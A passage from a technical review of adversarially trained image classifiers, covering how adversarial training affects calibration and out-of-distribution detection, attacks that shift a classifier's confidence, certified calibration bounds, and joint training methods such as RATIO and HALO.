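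Croce and colleagues computed ECE with 15 bins. They then chose the temperature that minimised each model's ECE, whereas Guo and colleagues had minimised NLL. For most robust models this temperature was below 1, which means the models were underconfident before rescaling. The only overconfident models in the l-infinity comparison were the ordinary network and one trained to maximise the distance from each image to the decision boundary.

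Temperature scaling closed most, but not all, of the calibration gap between robust and ordinary models, so much of the error is a uniform bias.

Most models trained against l2 attacks were also underconfident and less well calibrated than the ordinary network. One exception had an ECE of 1.41% before scaling, compared with 3.71% for the ordinary network. The other had an ECE of 1.00% after scaling, compared with 1.11%, but this difference is too small to matter.

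The 70% figure belongs to a model by Pang and colleagues, and adversarial training is probably not the main cause. Grabinski and colleagues found very low confidence in a design by Pang's team whether or not they trained it on attacked pictures. This design, which is probably the one behind the 70%, uses a hypersphere embedding: it normalises the network's internal features and the weights of its last layer. If both have length 1, each logit is the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1. With ten classes, the highest confidence the softmax can then produce is

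$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 9e^{-1}} \approx 0.45$$

unless the network multiplies its logits by a constant first. Under this ceiling, a network with 85% accuracy has an ECE of at least 40%, however well it has learned the task. Multiplying the logits has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so this fault is easy to repair. It also has little influence on the average. If the 21% covers the 39 l-infinity CIFAR-10 models in the collection, leaving out the worst one lowers it to about 20%.

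### Why the two findings seem to conflict

Grabinski and colleagues took 71 robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture, without extra data. In this respect their comparison is better than one with a single ordinary network, because the architecture also affects confidence. These are their average ECEs on CIFAR-10:

| Models | Unaltered pictures | PGD attack | Square Attack |
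|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The 0.67 for ordinary networks cannot be the usual ECE. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is right about 95% of the time, so even if it gave every answer a confidence of 100%, its ECE would be only about 0.05. Using the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, instead of their mean, would raise this maximum to 0.22. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE with a free exponent, and with a very large exponent the result approaches the biggest gap in any group of predictions. An overconfident network could reach 0.67 on that measure, but this explanation is a guess. The value also hardly changes under PGD, although PGD leaves ordinary networks with almost no correct answers.

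Independent measurements in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) support the lower baseline. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had an ECE of 3.1% after ordinary training and 20.7% after adversarial training. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the figures were 3.7% and 9.0%. The paper calculates ECE using groups with equal numbers of predictions instead of equal confidence intervals, but this cannot account for a difference between 3% and 67%.

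The claim in the title of Grabinski and colleagues' paper can still be true, because they define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, and a model can have low overconfidence in this sense but a high ECE. Suppose an ordinary network is right 95% of the time, with an average confidence of 99% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is then 98%, three points above its accuracy. Now suppose a robust network is right 85% of the time, with average confidences of 68% and 45%. Its overall average is about 65%, twenty points below its accuracy, so it is much worse calibrated overall even though it is much less overconfident on its mistakes.

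Grabinski and colleagues write that robust models are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. A weakness of their overconfidence measure is that a model can score well by giving low confidence to every prediction.

A better test is whether confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. AUROC can also measure this, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust and ordinary models performed about equally well on average on clean images. Among their 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, the ordinary one had an AUROC of 89.6%, a robust one had 85.2%, and another robust one with a modified method of downsampling its feature maps had 89.0%.

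Under PGD the ordinary network fell to 9.4%, so its wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than its few correct ones. The two robust networks reached 95.9% and 98.3%. In telling correctly classified clean pictures from attacked pictures that had fooled the model, robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 92.2% under PGD and ordinary ones 51.7%. The gap was smaller under the gradient-free Square Attack, which is unlike the attacks used in training, with averages of 92.5% and 84.3%. Neither attack targeted the confidence score itself, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against one that did.

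### How attacked training pictures lower confidence

Adversarial images are harder to classify than clean ones, so adversarial training favours moderate confidence. The network then uses the same weights on clean images, which it classifies correctly more often, so higher confidence would be justified.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, turned this idea into a short derivation for two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the true probability that a given picture belongs to A, and $\alpha$ the probability that the network gives to A. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss at $\alpha = z$, which is perfect calibration. Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the correct label by $\beta$, whichever label is correct. The expected loss becomes

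$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

This value is closer to one half than $z$ is. For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the best output is 0.86. If the network gave 0.90, it would assign a probability of only 0.05 to the true label of an attacked picture from class B. Lowering the output to 0.86 raises that probability to 0.09 and reduces the expected loss from 0.446 to 0.430. With $\beta = 0.25$, the best output is 0.70, which is 20 points below the true probability.

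The derivation treats $\beta$ as fixed, but in a real network the attacker's influence changes during training and depends on the confidence itself. Ledda and colleagues also acknowledge that it covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. The derivation explains the direction of the error better than its size.

The direction does match their measurements on 23 robust models from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They used a signed expected calibration error (ECE), in which positive values mean underconfidence. On unaltered images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 7 of the 8 ImageNet models had positive values, with averages of 19% and 11.5%. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in a signed average, so a value near zero does not guarantee good calibration, but cancellation cannot produce a value as large as 19%.

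The underconfidence has persisted as robustness has improved. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2019, with 87.0% clean accuracy, had a signed error of 9%. Four of the five networks from 2023 had clean accuracies between 92% and 93% and signed errors between 27% and 32%.

### Easily attacked pictures

The calibration of a single network also varies from image to image. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, studied ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ran an l2 attack on each test image to search for the smallest change that would alter the predicted label, then sorted the images by the size of this change into ten equal groups.

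Accuracy and confidence were both lowest on the images that were easiest to attack, but confidence fell less than accuracy, so the networks were most overconfident on these images. ECE was close to zero on the images that were hardest to attack. Results on ImageNet followed the same general trend, except that the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. Predictions on easily attacked images also varied more between separately trained copies of the same network.

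If a small change can push an image into another class, the image lies close to the decision boundary, and the classifier's confidence ought to be low. Qin and colleagues used this idea to improve label smoothing. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 100% on the correct label. Label smoothing moves some of that probability to the other labels, for example by aiming for 91% on the correct label and 1% on each of the other nine.

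Their method, adaptive label smoothing, sets a separate target for each of ten groups of training pictures, from easily attacked to hard to attack. After every pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy on validation pictures in the same group and adjusts the target $t$:

$$t \leftarrow t - a\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

where $a$ controls the size of the adjustment. If the network is overconfident on a group, the target for that group falls.

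The table gives ECE in per cent. The corruptions include noise, blur and weather effects, and the results for corrupted images are averages over the types of corruption.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
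| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Increasing the number of groups from one to ten isolates the benefit of knowing which images are easy to attack. The gain is largest on corrupted CIFAR-10, where ECE falls from 9.6% to 6.4%. An ensemble does better on corrupted ImageNet but must run several networks for each prediction.

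This method is for calibration rather than defence, because it uses attacks only to rank images and trains on unaltered ones. The link between vulnerability to attack and poor calibration also does not imply that adversarial training fixes calibration. Qin and colleagues tested one variant of adversarial training, which teaches the network to be less confident on attacked images. Its ECE was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than with ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, higher than with ordinary training.

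### Attacks on confidence

An attacker may want to change a classifier's confidence rather than its label. If a doctor reviews uncertain diagnoses, raising the confidence of a doubtful case keeps it from review, while lowering the confidence of many clear cases overwhelms the doctor with unnecessary reviews. Staff who monitor only accuracy will not notice either attack if the labels stay the same.

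Ledda and colleagues tested both attacks on their 23 robust models, using 150 steps of PGD with limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To raise confidence, the attack pushes the probability of the predicted label towards 100%. To lower it, the attack pushes all the probabilities towards equality. Averaging their published signed errors within three sets of models gives the following percentages, where positive values again mean underconfidence:

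| Models | Confidence lowered | No attack | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 15 models | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| ImageNet, four ResNets | 18 | 6 | −19 |
| ImageNet, four newer and larger networks | 27 | 17 | 3 |

An attack that raises confidence brought 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models closer to perfect calibration. This protection is weak because it depends on the models being badly calibrated to begin with. The four ImageNet ResNets were only slightly underconfident on average, and the same attack made all of them overconfident, by 12 to 28 points. Correcting a robust model with temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so an attack that raises confidence may then do more harm.

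The size of the change an attacker can cause measures resistance better than the final error does. Ledda and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest predictive entropy that their attacks could reach for each image. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can range from 0 to 2.30, the average gap for most models was between 0.34 and 0.92. One model had a gap of only 0.15, but they marked that result as unreliable because the model's design is known to mask gradients.

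Models with higher robust accuracy tended to have smaller gaps, but the relationship was loose. The model with the smallest reliable gap had a robust accuracy of 52.5%, while the model with the largest gap had 63.9%. The model with the smallest reliable gap also had the largest signed error of any model on unaltered images, at 39%, so its confidence was hard to change partly because it was low on nearly every image.

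These tests include no ordinary networks, but Emde and colleagues attacked both kinds. Their attacks change confidence as much as possible without changing the predicted label. There are four versions, because the attacker can raise or lower the probability of either the predicted label or the true one. The limits were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet, and the figures are ECEs in per cent:

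| Dataset and training | No attack | Predicted label raised | Predicted label lowered | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.06 | 5.19 | 11.87 | 18.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.69 | 11.92 | 25.59 | 25.59 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.70 | 23.72 | 25.17 | 47.23 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.03 | 0.91 | 13.54 | 13.54 |

The worst attack on the ordinary networks lowers the probability they assign to the true label. This reduces confidence when the network is right and can increase it when the network is wrong, so the confidence is misleading in both cases. The attacker needs to know the true labels.

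Adversarial training greatly reduces how much an attack can raise the ECE. On CIFAR-10, the worst attack adds 15.7 points to the ordinary network's ECE and 4.9 to the robust network's. On ImageNet, it adds 43.5 and 4.5 points respectively. But the robust CIFAR-10 network has such a high ECE before the attack that it remains worse calibrated than the ordinary one when both are attacked. On ImageNet, adversarial training raises the initial ECE by less, and the robust network has a much lower ECE than the ordinary one under the worst attack.

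### Certified calibration

A stronger attack might find larger errors than these, so Emde and colleagues looked for a limit on the harm any permitted attack could do. They start from randomised smoothing, which guarantees that no change to a given image of l2 size up to $R$ can alter its predicted label. Earlier work extended this guarantee to confidence, with a lower bound $l_n$ and an upper bound $u_n$ on the confidence for image $n$. These bounds apply to single images and do not directly show how large the calibration error of a whole test set can become.

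For the Brier score, the answer is simple. The version they use is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The worst case sets every correct prediction to its lowest possible confidence and every wrong prediction to its highest:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\right]$$

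where $N$ is the number of pictures. No attack within the limit can produce a higher score.

The confidences that maximise the Brier score do not always maximise ECE, because errors can cancel within a group. Suppose an attacker can set the confidence of one correct prediction between 0.62 and 0.69, and that of one wrong prediction to at most 0.64. The Brier score is worst at 0.62 and 0.64. If confidence is divided into 15 equal intervals, both predictions fall in the same group, where accuracy is 50% and average confidence is 63%, so ECE is 13%. If the attacker instead raises the correct prediction's confidence to 0.69, it moves into the next group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two groups are then 31 and 64 points, and ECE rises to 47.5%, even though the correct prediction's confidence is now more appropriate.

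Finding the highest ECE therefore means choosing a confidence for every picture and deciding which group each picture falls in. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it approximately. If the solver misses the worst combination, the resulting ECE is too low, so they call the result an approximate certificate. It is less secure than the bound on the Brier score.

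Emde and colleagues also use adversarial calibration training, which adds attacks designed to increase the Brier score or the approximate worst-case ECE, instead of relying on attacks designed only to cause a wrong label. They report that this can improve certified calibration. The guarantees apply to smoothed classifiers and l2 changes, so they do not cover the l-infinity models in RobustBench.

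## Out-of-distribution detection by adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's confidence on familiar images and can also change its confidence on unfamiliar ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends on how the two compare.

### Detection on unaltered inputs

Croce and colleagues measured out-of-distribution detection for the CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench, using the highest class probability as the score. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, SVHN and a collection of texture photographs. Networks trained against l-infinity attacks by various methods detected these images less well than ordinary networks. Extra training data can improve detection in ordinary networks, but it brought no similar improvement in the robust ones. Networks trained against l2 attacks detected the images about as well as ordinary networks.

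Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found a clearer loss for l2 training. They trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings apart from the defence. These are the AUROCs, in per cent, with no attack on the detector:

| Unfamiliar data | Ordinary training | Adversarial, l2 limit 0.25 | Adversarial, l2 limit 0.5 |
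|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.8 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 95.6 | 92.5 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet without the CIFAR-10 classes | 91.6 | 89.0 | 85.9 |
| Uniform random noise | 95.0 | 94.6 | 83.2 |

The loss grows with the perturbation limit on all five datasets. The two papers may disagree partly because their baselines differ. The ordinary network of Augustin and colleagues had 96.2% clean accuracy, while the one in RobustBench had 94.8%, and a stronger baseline makes the same robust network look worse.

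An older adversarially trained network with a perturbation limit of 0.5 scored 46.1% on random noise, so it tended to be more confident about noise than about images of real animals and vehicles. Augustin and colleagues attribute the better results of their own robust networks to heavier data augmentation.

*HALO* reports AUROCs of 71.7% on CIFAR-100, 73.7% on textures and 80.1% on SVHN for an 18-layer network trained with TRADES at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Different papers report between about 90% and 96.8% on SVHN for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The 80.1% is well below that range, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the training settings and detection scores differ.

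### How the scores come to overlap

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so a classifier with low confidence on familiar images can still separate them from unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling can change the ranking of confidences only when there are more than two classes, and Augustin and colleagues found that it had little effect on AUROC even then. Detection suffers when many familiar images receive the same moderate confidence as unfamiliar ones.

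A robust network can separate familiar from unfamiliar images less reliably than an ordinary network, even if the gap in average confidence is the same. Suppose the ordinary network gives 99% confidence to nine familiar images out of ten and 59% to the tenth, and gives 80% to half of the unfamiliar images and 50% to the other half. The robust network gives 95% to half of the familiar images and 65% to the rest, and gives 70% to half of the unfamiliar images and 30% to the rest. In both networks, average confidence is 30 points higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. But the ordinary network's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, is 95%. The robust network's AUROC is 75%, because half of its familiar images rank below half of the unfamiliar ones.

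The networks of Augustin and colleagues resemble this example. After temperature scaling, average confidence on familiar images is close to accuracy, so it was about 96% for the ordinary network and 91% for the robust network with a limit of 0.5. On unfamiliar images, average confidence was 62% and 56%, respectively. Both networks were therefore about 35 points more confident on familiar images, yet the average AUROC over all the unfamiliar datasets was 94.2% for the ordinary network and 88.9% for the robust one. This difference in AUROC must come from how the confidences spread around their averages.

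The spread is probably wider because a robust network must give nearly the same output everywhere within the perturbation limit. An ordinary network can assign 99% probability to "cat" for a picture of an odd-looking cat, even if a small change to the picture would switch its answer to "dog". For such a picture, a robust network has to split the probability more evenly between the two labels.

### Accuracy and training recipes

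Robust networks are also less accurate, which could by itself weaken detection. Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers tend to detect unfamiliar inputs better, and many researchers assumed that any gain in accuracy would also improve detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this assumption in *One Model, Many Behaviors* on 56 networks with the same 50-layer architecture, all trained on ImageNet. The networks differed only in how they were trained. Some were adversarially trained against PGD, while others used stronger data augmentation, contrastive learning or improved training schedules.

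Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a trained network without retraining it, on eight unfamiliar datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to the baseline network's 76.2%, then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below the baseline and −0.08 above it, so extra accuracy above the baseline made little difference on average.

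The adversarially trained networks make up most of the group below the baseline. They have both low accuracy and weak detection, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of lower accuracy from other effects of adversarial training. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training also compresses the margins between logits, which would bring confidences closer together. They cite an earlier study that found a similar rise among networks trained with wrong labels, so accuracy probably plays some part.

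In the range below the baseline, AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for scores based on confidence, such as the highest class probability, but only modestly for scores based on the distance between an input's internal features and those of training images. Adversarial training may therefore reduce detection performance less when the detector uses a distance score.

Like adversarial training, MixUp and CutMix can harm out-of-distribution detection. They blend or splice pairs of training images to improve accuracy, but they also narrow the range of the largest logits and compress the network's features, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

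### Two directions of attack

All of these results concern unaltered inputs. An attacker can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar or familiar inputs look unfamiliar, and the consequences differ. *HALO* gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down when its camera shows an anomaly such as fog. If an attacker makes fog look like ordinary driving conditions, the car keeps its speed. If the attacker makes a clear road look anomalous, the car slows down or changes its route unnecessarily.

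Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, write both attacks as one PGD update:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\, s\, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x S(x_t)\right)$$

Here $S$ is the detector's score, which is higher for inputs that look unfamiliar, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker sets $s = +1$ for familiar inputs to raise their scores and $s = -1$ for unfamiliar ones to lower theirs.

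Attacking both kinds of input is more damaging than attacking one. Suppose a detector gives a familiar image a score of 0.2 and an unfamiliar one 0.8, and the attacker can shift any score by 0.4. Raising only the familiar score gives 0.6 against 0.8, and lowering only the unfamiliar score gives 0.2 against 0.4, so the detector still ranks the two images correctly. If the attacker does both, the scores become 0.6 and 0.4, and the detector ranks the images incorrectly.

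### Four networks on a toy problem

*HALO* uses a toy problem with two familiar classes and two regions of outliers to test which kinds of training protect against each attack. Each class and each outlier region is a square, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 in each coordinate. Every outlier differs from every familiar point by at least 4 in at least one coordinate, so the two can't coincide even if both are attacked.

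The paper trains four small networks on a thousand points from each of the three distributions. All four learn to classify the familiar points and to be uncertain on the outliers, and they differ only in which points the trainer attacks:

| Points attacked in training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Perfect on unaltered points, but attacks succeed against both classification and detection |
| Familiar points | Attacked familiar points keep their correct class, but some attacked outliers escape detection |
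| Outliers | The detector catches attacked outliers, but attacks on familiar points still succeed |
| Both | Perfect classification and detection under every permitted change |

In this problem, each kind of adversarial training protects only against the attack it uses. Training did not require the network in the second row to be stable around the outliers, so its region of high uncertainty ends too close to them. A small perturbation moves an outlier out of that region.

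The test outliers come from the same squares as the training outliers. In real use, detectors receive kinds of images that were not in the training set, so perfect results here are weak evidence of how well detection works on photographs. The two kinds of protection are also less sharply separated on photographs, as the experiments with RATIO show.

### RATIO: attacking familiar images and outliers

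Augustin and colleagues developed RATIO, which applies adversarial training to familiar images and outliers together. Its objective is

$$\min_f \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_i} L(y, f(z))\right]}_{\text{familiar images}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max_{\|z-x'\|_2 \le \epsilon_o} L(u, f(z))\right]}_{\text{outliers}}$$

The part for familiar images is ordinary adversarial training, where $z$ is the attacked version of an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\epsilon_i$ is the perturbation limit.

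In the part for outliers, the target $u$ gives every one of the $K$ classes the same probability, $1/K$. The loss is

$$L(u, f(z)) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(z)$$

With ten classes, this loss is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If the network gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally, the loss is 6.12. An attacker who tries to raise the loss within distance $\epsilon_o$ of the outlier $x'$ therefore looks for a version that makes the network confident, and training then reduces that confidence. The weight $\lambda$ represents how common unfamiliar inputs are relative to familiar ones when the network is in use.

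Other methods are special cases of this formula. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only adversarial training. Setting both distances to zero gives outlier exposure without attacks. Setting only $\epsilon_i$ to zero gives ACET, an earlier method that attacks outliers but not familiar images.

For CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. They set $\epsilon_o$ to 1 and $\epsilon_i$ to either 0.25 or 0.5. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an l2 limit of 0.5. For detection under attack, they changed only the unfamiliar images, with an l2 limit of 1. All figures are percentages, and the AUROCs are averages over six unfamiliar datasets:

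| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, unfamiliar images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 |

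Outlier exposure gives the best detection on unaltered images, but it fails almost completely under attack because the network learned to be uncertain only on the original outliers, not on slightly altered ones.

Training on attacked familiar images gives some protection against attacks on unfamiliar ones. It raises the AUROC under attack from 1.6% to 57.4%, though this is still only slightly better than guessing. Conversely, ACET attacks only outliers during training, yet it correctly classifies 52.3% of attacked familiar images. Protection against one attack therefore partly carries over to the other, unlike in the toy problem.

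RATIO with a perturbation limit of 0.25 matches the robust accuracy of adversarial training with a limit of 0.5. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher, and it detects out-of-distribution images far better, both with and without an attack. Compared with ordinary training, its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower and its detection on unaltered images is slightly better.

Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on attacked outliers teaches the network to ignore misleading features, in familiar images as well. They add that RATIO trains on more images, which reduces overfitting. The outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, of which CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset, so they provide closely related data that plain adversarial training lacked. The comparison does not show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the method and how much from the additional images.

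The average AUROC overstates RATIO's performance on photographs too, because two of the six unfamiliar datasets consist of noise. For the version with a limit of 0.25, the AUROC under attack was 99.8% on uniform noise but 73.0% on CIFAR-100. Its average over the four sets of photographs is 79.2%, five points lower than the figure in the table.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the same version of RATIO had 74.4% clean and 42.4% robust accuracy, compared with 81.5% and zero for the ordinary network. It therefore lost 7.1 points of clean accuracy instead of 2.6. Its AUROC averaged 86.9% without an attack and 54.5% with one. The average under attack includes 97.5% on uniform noise and 28.9% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone, with a limit of 0.5, reached 27.3% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, so training on attacked outliers brought almost no benefit where the unfamiliar images most resembled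 the familiar ones.

RATIO also worsens calibration. Before temperature scaling, the version with a limit of 0.25 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.0% on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.1% for adversarial training with a limit of 0.5. The RATIO model was underconfident because half of its training images were outliers.

Augustin and colleagues then mixed the test images with an equal number of outliers and labelled the outliers at random, so predictions on them would be right only one time in ten. On this mixture, RATIO's ECE fell to 6.6%, while the adversarially trained network's rose to 24.2%. RATIO's low confidence therefore suits a setting where half the inputs are unfamiliar. For familiar images alone, temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, leaving 2.7%.

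### HALO: separate terms for accuracy and stability

RATIO trains only on attacked images, in most of its experiments, and its authors never attacked familiar images to fool the detector. The method in *HALO*, also called HALO, keeps unaltered images in the objective, and the paper tests attacks in both directions. The method extends TRADES to outliers. For a familiar image $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

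$$\ell_{\text{familiar}} = \text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta_1 \max_{\delta}\, \text{KL}(f(x), f(x+\delta)) + \gamma\, \text{CE}(f(x+2\delta), \tilde{y})$$

and for an outlier it is

$$\ell_{\text{outlier}} = \text{KL}(f(x), u) + \beta_2 \max_{\delta}\, \text{KL}(f(x), f(x+\delta))$$

The total loss is the average familiar loss plus $\eta$ times the average outlier loss. CE is the usual classification loss, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

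- $\text{CE}(f(x), y)$ trains the network to label the unaltered familiar image correctly.
- $\text{KL}(f(x), u)$ pushes the prediction on an unaltered outlier towards equal probabilities. It equals $\log K$ minus the predictive entropy, so reducing it is the same as raising the entropy.
- The terms weighted by $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ penalise the largest change in prediction that an attacker can cause. A familiar image starts with a confident prediction, so the attacker tends to make it less certain. An outlier starts with nearly equal probabilities, so the attacker tends to make it more certain. The same formula therefore produces both kinds of attack.
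- The term weighted by $\gamma$ moves the image twice as far as the attack did and uses the label $\tilde{y}$ that an ordinary network gives to the attacked image $x+\delta$. This helper term discourages the robust network from keeping its prediction unchanged far beyond the perturbation limit, which costs clean accuracy.

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10, an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and 40 steps of PGD against the detector's score. The table averages the published AUROCs over six unfamiliar datasets, in per cent:

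| Method | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

ATOM adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and is trained on attacks against outliers only. It resists attacks on unfamiliar images but fails when the attacker changes familiar ones, as the toy problem would suggest. TRADES is trained on attacks against familiar images only, yet its AUROCs are similar under both attacks, so the toy result for this kind of training does not hold for photographs.

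ALOE uses the same objective as RATIO, but with l-infinity attacks. Its figures are much lower than those Augustin and colleagues reported, even when the attacker changes only unfamiliar images. This gap suggests that strong l2 results for this objective may not hold for l-infinity attacks, but it does not contradict the earlier results, because the attack limits, outlier collections and training schedules all differ.

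ATD trains a separate network to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs, using the features of a robust classifier. Its average under both attacks depends heavily on MNIST, where it reaches 95.5%. Without MNIST, the average is 39.6%, below the 48.6% of TRADES and the 58.8% of HALO.

HALO has the highest average in every column with an attack. But when both kinds of input are attacked, its average is 61.8%, not far above the 50% that a detector would get by flagging everything. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, HALO scores 48.9%.

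### What joint training costs

A separate experiment tunes each method to roughly the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which makes the costs easier to see. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.6 | 48.0 | 71.9 | 46.3 |
| TRADES with the helper term | 83.6 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 43.7 |
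| HALO without the helper term | 83.4 | 47.1 | 90.2 | 58.8 |
| HALO | 84.2 | 47.6 | 92.0 | 60.4 |

HALO's clean accuracy is about ten points lower than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's, but no lower than that of TRADES with the helper term. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from making the classifier robust rather than from adding outliers, although giving the outliers a larger weight $\eta$ slightly reduces both clean and robust accuracy.

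Most of the gain in detection comes from the outliers, and the helper term adds about two points. On unaltered inputs, HALO does worse than outlier exposure alone, reaching 83.4% against 90.6% with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. HALO also needs a collection of outliers, and the trainer has to attack both these and the familiar images at every update.

In principle, an engineer can favour one direction of attack by changing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but in practice the effect is small. The best settings found in *HALO* raised the average AUROC in that direction by only about half a point.

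With additional CIFAR-10-like pictures, a slightly different network and longer training, HALO's average AUROC improved except when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked. It rose from 91.1% to 93.3% without an attack, from 77.8% to 80.0% when only familiar images were attacked, and from 79.6% to 80.1% when only unfamiliar ones were. When both were attacked, it fell from 61.8% to 60.8%.

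The paper also checks whether HALO only appears robust because it hides its gradients, which is called gradient masking. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was weaker than PGD, and so were adversarial images made to attack ATD. Increasing PGD steps from 40 to 120 changed the AUROC by less than a tenth of a point. These checks make gradient masking less likely but do not rule out a stronger adaptive attack.

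### Harder familiar data

HALO's advantage was smaller when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. At the same limit of 8/255, its clean accuracy was 60.5% and its robust accuracy 22.8%. Its average AUROC was 77.2% without an attack and 52.0% when the attacker changed only one kind of input, familiar or unfamiliar. When the attacker changed both, HALO and TRADES each had an AUROC of 30.0%, so training on attacked outliers gave no extra protection against this combined attack.

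The larger number of classes accounts for only part of this. Training on only 25 of the 100 classes raised the AUROC from 24.1% to 30.7% when CIFAR-10 was the unfamiliar data and both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked. *HALO* suggests that the variety of the images may matter more, but does not test this.

Results were much better on a narrower task. With German traffic signs as the familiar data and texture photographs as the unfamiliar data, HALO had an AUROC of 99.8% without an attack and 94.3% when both the signs and the textures were attacked. Outlier exposure alone fell from 98.8% to 0.4%. However, textures look nothing like traffic signs, so damaged signs or signs from another country would be a harder test.

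### Changing the detector after training

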